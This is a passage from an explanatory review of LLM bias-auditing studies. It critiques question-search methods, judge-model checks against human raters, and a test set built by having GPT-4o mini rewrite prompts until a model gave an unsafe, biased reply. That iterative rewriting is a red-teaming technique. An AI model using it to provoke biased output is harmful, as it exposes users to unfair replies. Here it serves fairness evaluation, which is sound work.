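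The search covered about 24,800 questions, and the researchers kept 405 for their final test set. They then used this set to test nine models that they hadn't used in the search. This was a good check, because a chance difference in one model's replies would rarely recur in another's.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the least bias. For sex, the average bias score ranged from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B, where 1 means no bias. More than 65% of the questions about sex produced a biased reply from at least one of the nine models. That figure would be 65% even if each model independently gave biased replies to only 11% of the questions.

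Fitness scores fell by about 40% when Abeliuk and colleagues replaced stated identities with names typical of those groups. Models may respond less to a name than to a direct statement of identity. But the search had selected questions that scored high in their original wording, so almost any rewording would tend to lower the scores. Abeliuk and colleagues cite other studies in which different cues for the same group led to inconsistent conclusions about bias. A tester who wants to know how a model treats real users should therefore prefer the cues those users are likely to give.

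### The check against human judges

Staab and colleagues recruited 75 people to check the judge model. Because many replies were about a page long, participants read summaries written by another language model. Each person compared the summaries for 15 questions and rated the differences on similar scales.

The survey also included two identical summaries, one labelled male and the other female. Twenty-six people, about a third, reported a difference. The researchers treated this as carelessness and excluded these people, along with two others who gave nearly constant ratings. Carelessness is the most likely explanation, but some may have seen a difference because they expected one. They had read in the instructions that the task was about differences between answers and the bias connected with them.

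Among the remaining 47, those the judge model scored higher generally also got higher human ratings. Two people rating the same question differed about as much as a person and the judge model did. These results support using the model to rank large numbers of questions, but not relying on its score for any single question.

The summaries may also have made differences between identities, including bias, more obvious than they were in the full replies, because the summarizing model had instructions to look for them. Staab and colleagues note that summarizing lost nuances of style, which could have hidden other differences.

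### 262 prompts selected for failure

Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues needed difficult prompts to test a system for repairing unfair replies (*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, 2027; online November 2026). They drew 360 from an existing dataset, balanced across nine kinds of bias. GPT-4o mini answered each prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each reply against 15 ethical guidelines without seeing the prompt.

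If the judge rated a reply safe, GPT-4o mini rewrote the prompt to make a biased reply more likely, for example by asking about typical characteristics of a group. The process stopped at the first unsafe reply or after five attempts. The researchers kept the 262 prompts that had produced an unsafe reply and dropped the other 98.

Like hand-picked sentences, a set of prompts chosen because they made a model fail proves that the model has a fault but can't show how often it is unfair in ordinary use. One model might give an unsafe reply to one ordinary prompt in ten, and another to one in a thousand. If testers rewrite prompts for each model until it fails, and keep only the failures, every prompt in both sets will have produced an unsafe reply, so the sets won't show the hundredfold difference.

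The 73% of prompts that the researchers kept doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use either, because each prompt had up to five chances to fail, and most of those used wording designed to provoke bias. If each of five attempts had a 23% chance of an unsafe reply, about 73% of prompts would fail at least once.

The set is much better suited to comparing remedies. In the repair system, one model answers, a second judges the answer, and a third revises it until the judge approves. Ordinary prompts often need no repair, so they are of little use for finding the best reviser. With GPT-4o mini in all three roles, 64% of the original prompts needed only one round, compared with 16% of the selected ones.

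A fair comparison changes only the reviser, because a stricter judge would increase the number of rounds regardless of the reviser. The study's eight combinations of models allow four such comparisons, shown here as the average number of rounds per prompt.

| Model answering | Model judging | GPT-4o mini revising | Claude Haiku 4.5 revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 2.20 | 2.10 |
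| GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.76 | 1.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | 4.03 | 2.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.74 | 1.37 |

Claude needed fewer rounds in all four comparisons, though two of the gaps are tiny. A few difficult prompts probably account for much of the largest gap, since one took 144 rounds and the median was two rounds for both revisers. Parziale and colleagues also report that every combination made all the replies safe, but this follows from the design, because the reviser kept revising each reply until the judge approved it. They did not measure whether the revised replies still answered the question well. The set contained only failures, so it also can't show whether a reviser spoils good replies to ordinary prompts.

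Comparing chat models on this set would be less fair because the researchers selected the prompts using GPT-4o mini's failures. Another model might have different weaknesses that the researchers did not search for. Staab and colleagues reduced this problem by using one group of models for the search and another for the comparison.

### What suggestions may do to the user's verdict

Suggested prompts can cover situations the user would not have thought to test. Staab and colleagues' questions include who should pay on a second date, how to advertise a used car and how to divide space on a community noticeboard. Practitioners in Ashktorab and colleagues' study struggled to invent sentences about toxic comments and might have welcomed such suggestions.

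But the questions reflect the assumptions about bias built into their generator. Staab and colleagues' set covers sex, race and religion, with only two values for sex, so a user who relied on it would not test for bias against disabled or non-binary people. The search also kept producing questions on the same subjects, such as dividing childcare, and the researchers removed about a third of the saved questions because they were too similar to others.

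GPT-5 mini wrote the questions and judged the replies, so the search favoured differences that this one model labels as bias. Claude Sonnet 4 also judged the replies about sex and gave similar scores. This makes it less likely that the scores reflect a quirk of one model, but both models could still miss the same things. Parziale and colleagues took their guidelines from the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make the two models they tested. A user who accepts the label "unsafe" therefore accepts a standard based on those companies' policies.

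People may not share the generator's standard or agree with one another. Gaba and colleagues showed 25 people some of ChatGPT's stories and asked whether they were biased or offensive. One non-binary participant was "definitely offended" that a story reduced a non-binary character to a struggle. Two men saw nothing wrong with the stories about non-binary people, and one of them called the plot perfect. A single bias score from a judge model would not show this disagreement.

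Some researchers ask people to choose among biases that software has already found. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), participants saw two cases in which AI characters' decisions differed by demographic group, and chose which one should get priority for a bias review. They read in the instructions that both differences were statistically significant. This method is reasonable for setting priorities, but choosing one case doesn't show that the participant considered either unfair.

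No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what people believed about a language model's fairness before and after they tested it themselves, with or without suggested prompts. Gaba and colleagues came closest by measuring trust in ChatGPT at the start and end of each interview, but their participants judged ready-made replies instead of choosing prompts. In the WeAudit study of image generators, Deng and colleagues relied on what participants recalled four months later. It is therefore unknown whether suggested prompts make people's beliefs about a model more accurate or just more negative.

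To find out whether prompts selected for failure mislead people, researchers could ask participants to guess how often a model gives men and women substantially different career advice. Half would then test the model with prompts selected for failure, and half with a random sample of ordinary requests. Everyone would then guess again. If the first group's guesses moved further from the measured rate, the selection would be misleading them. A tool might reduce this effect by showing how many questions its search tried, since 405 biased questions look less typical when users know the search tried 24,800.
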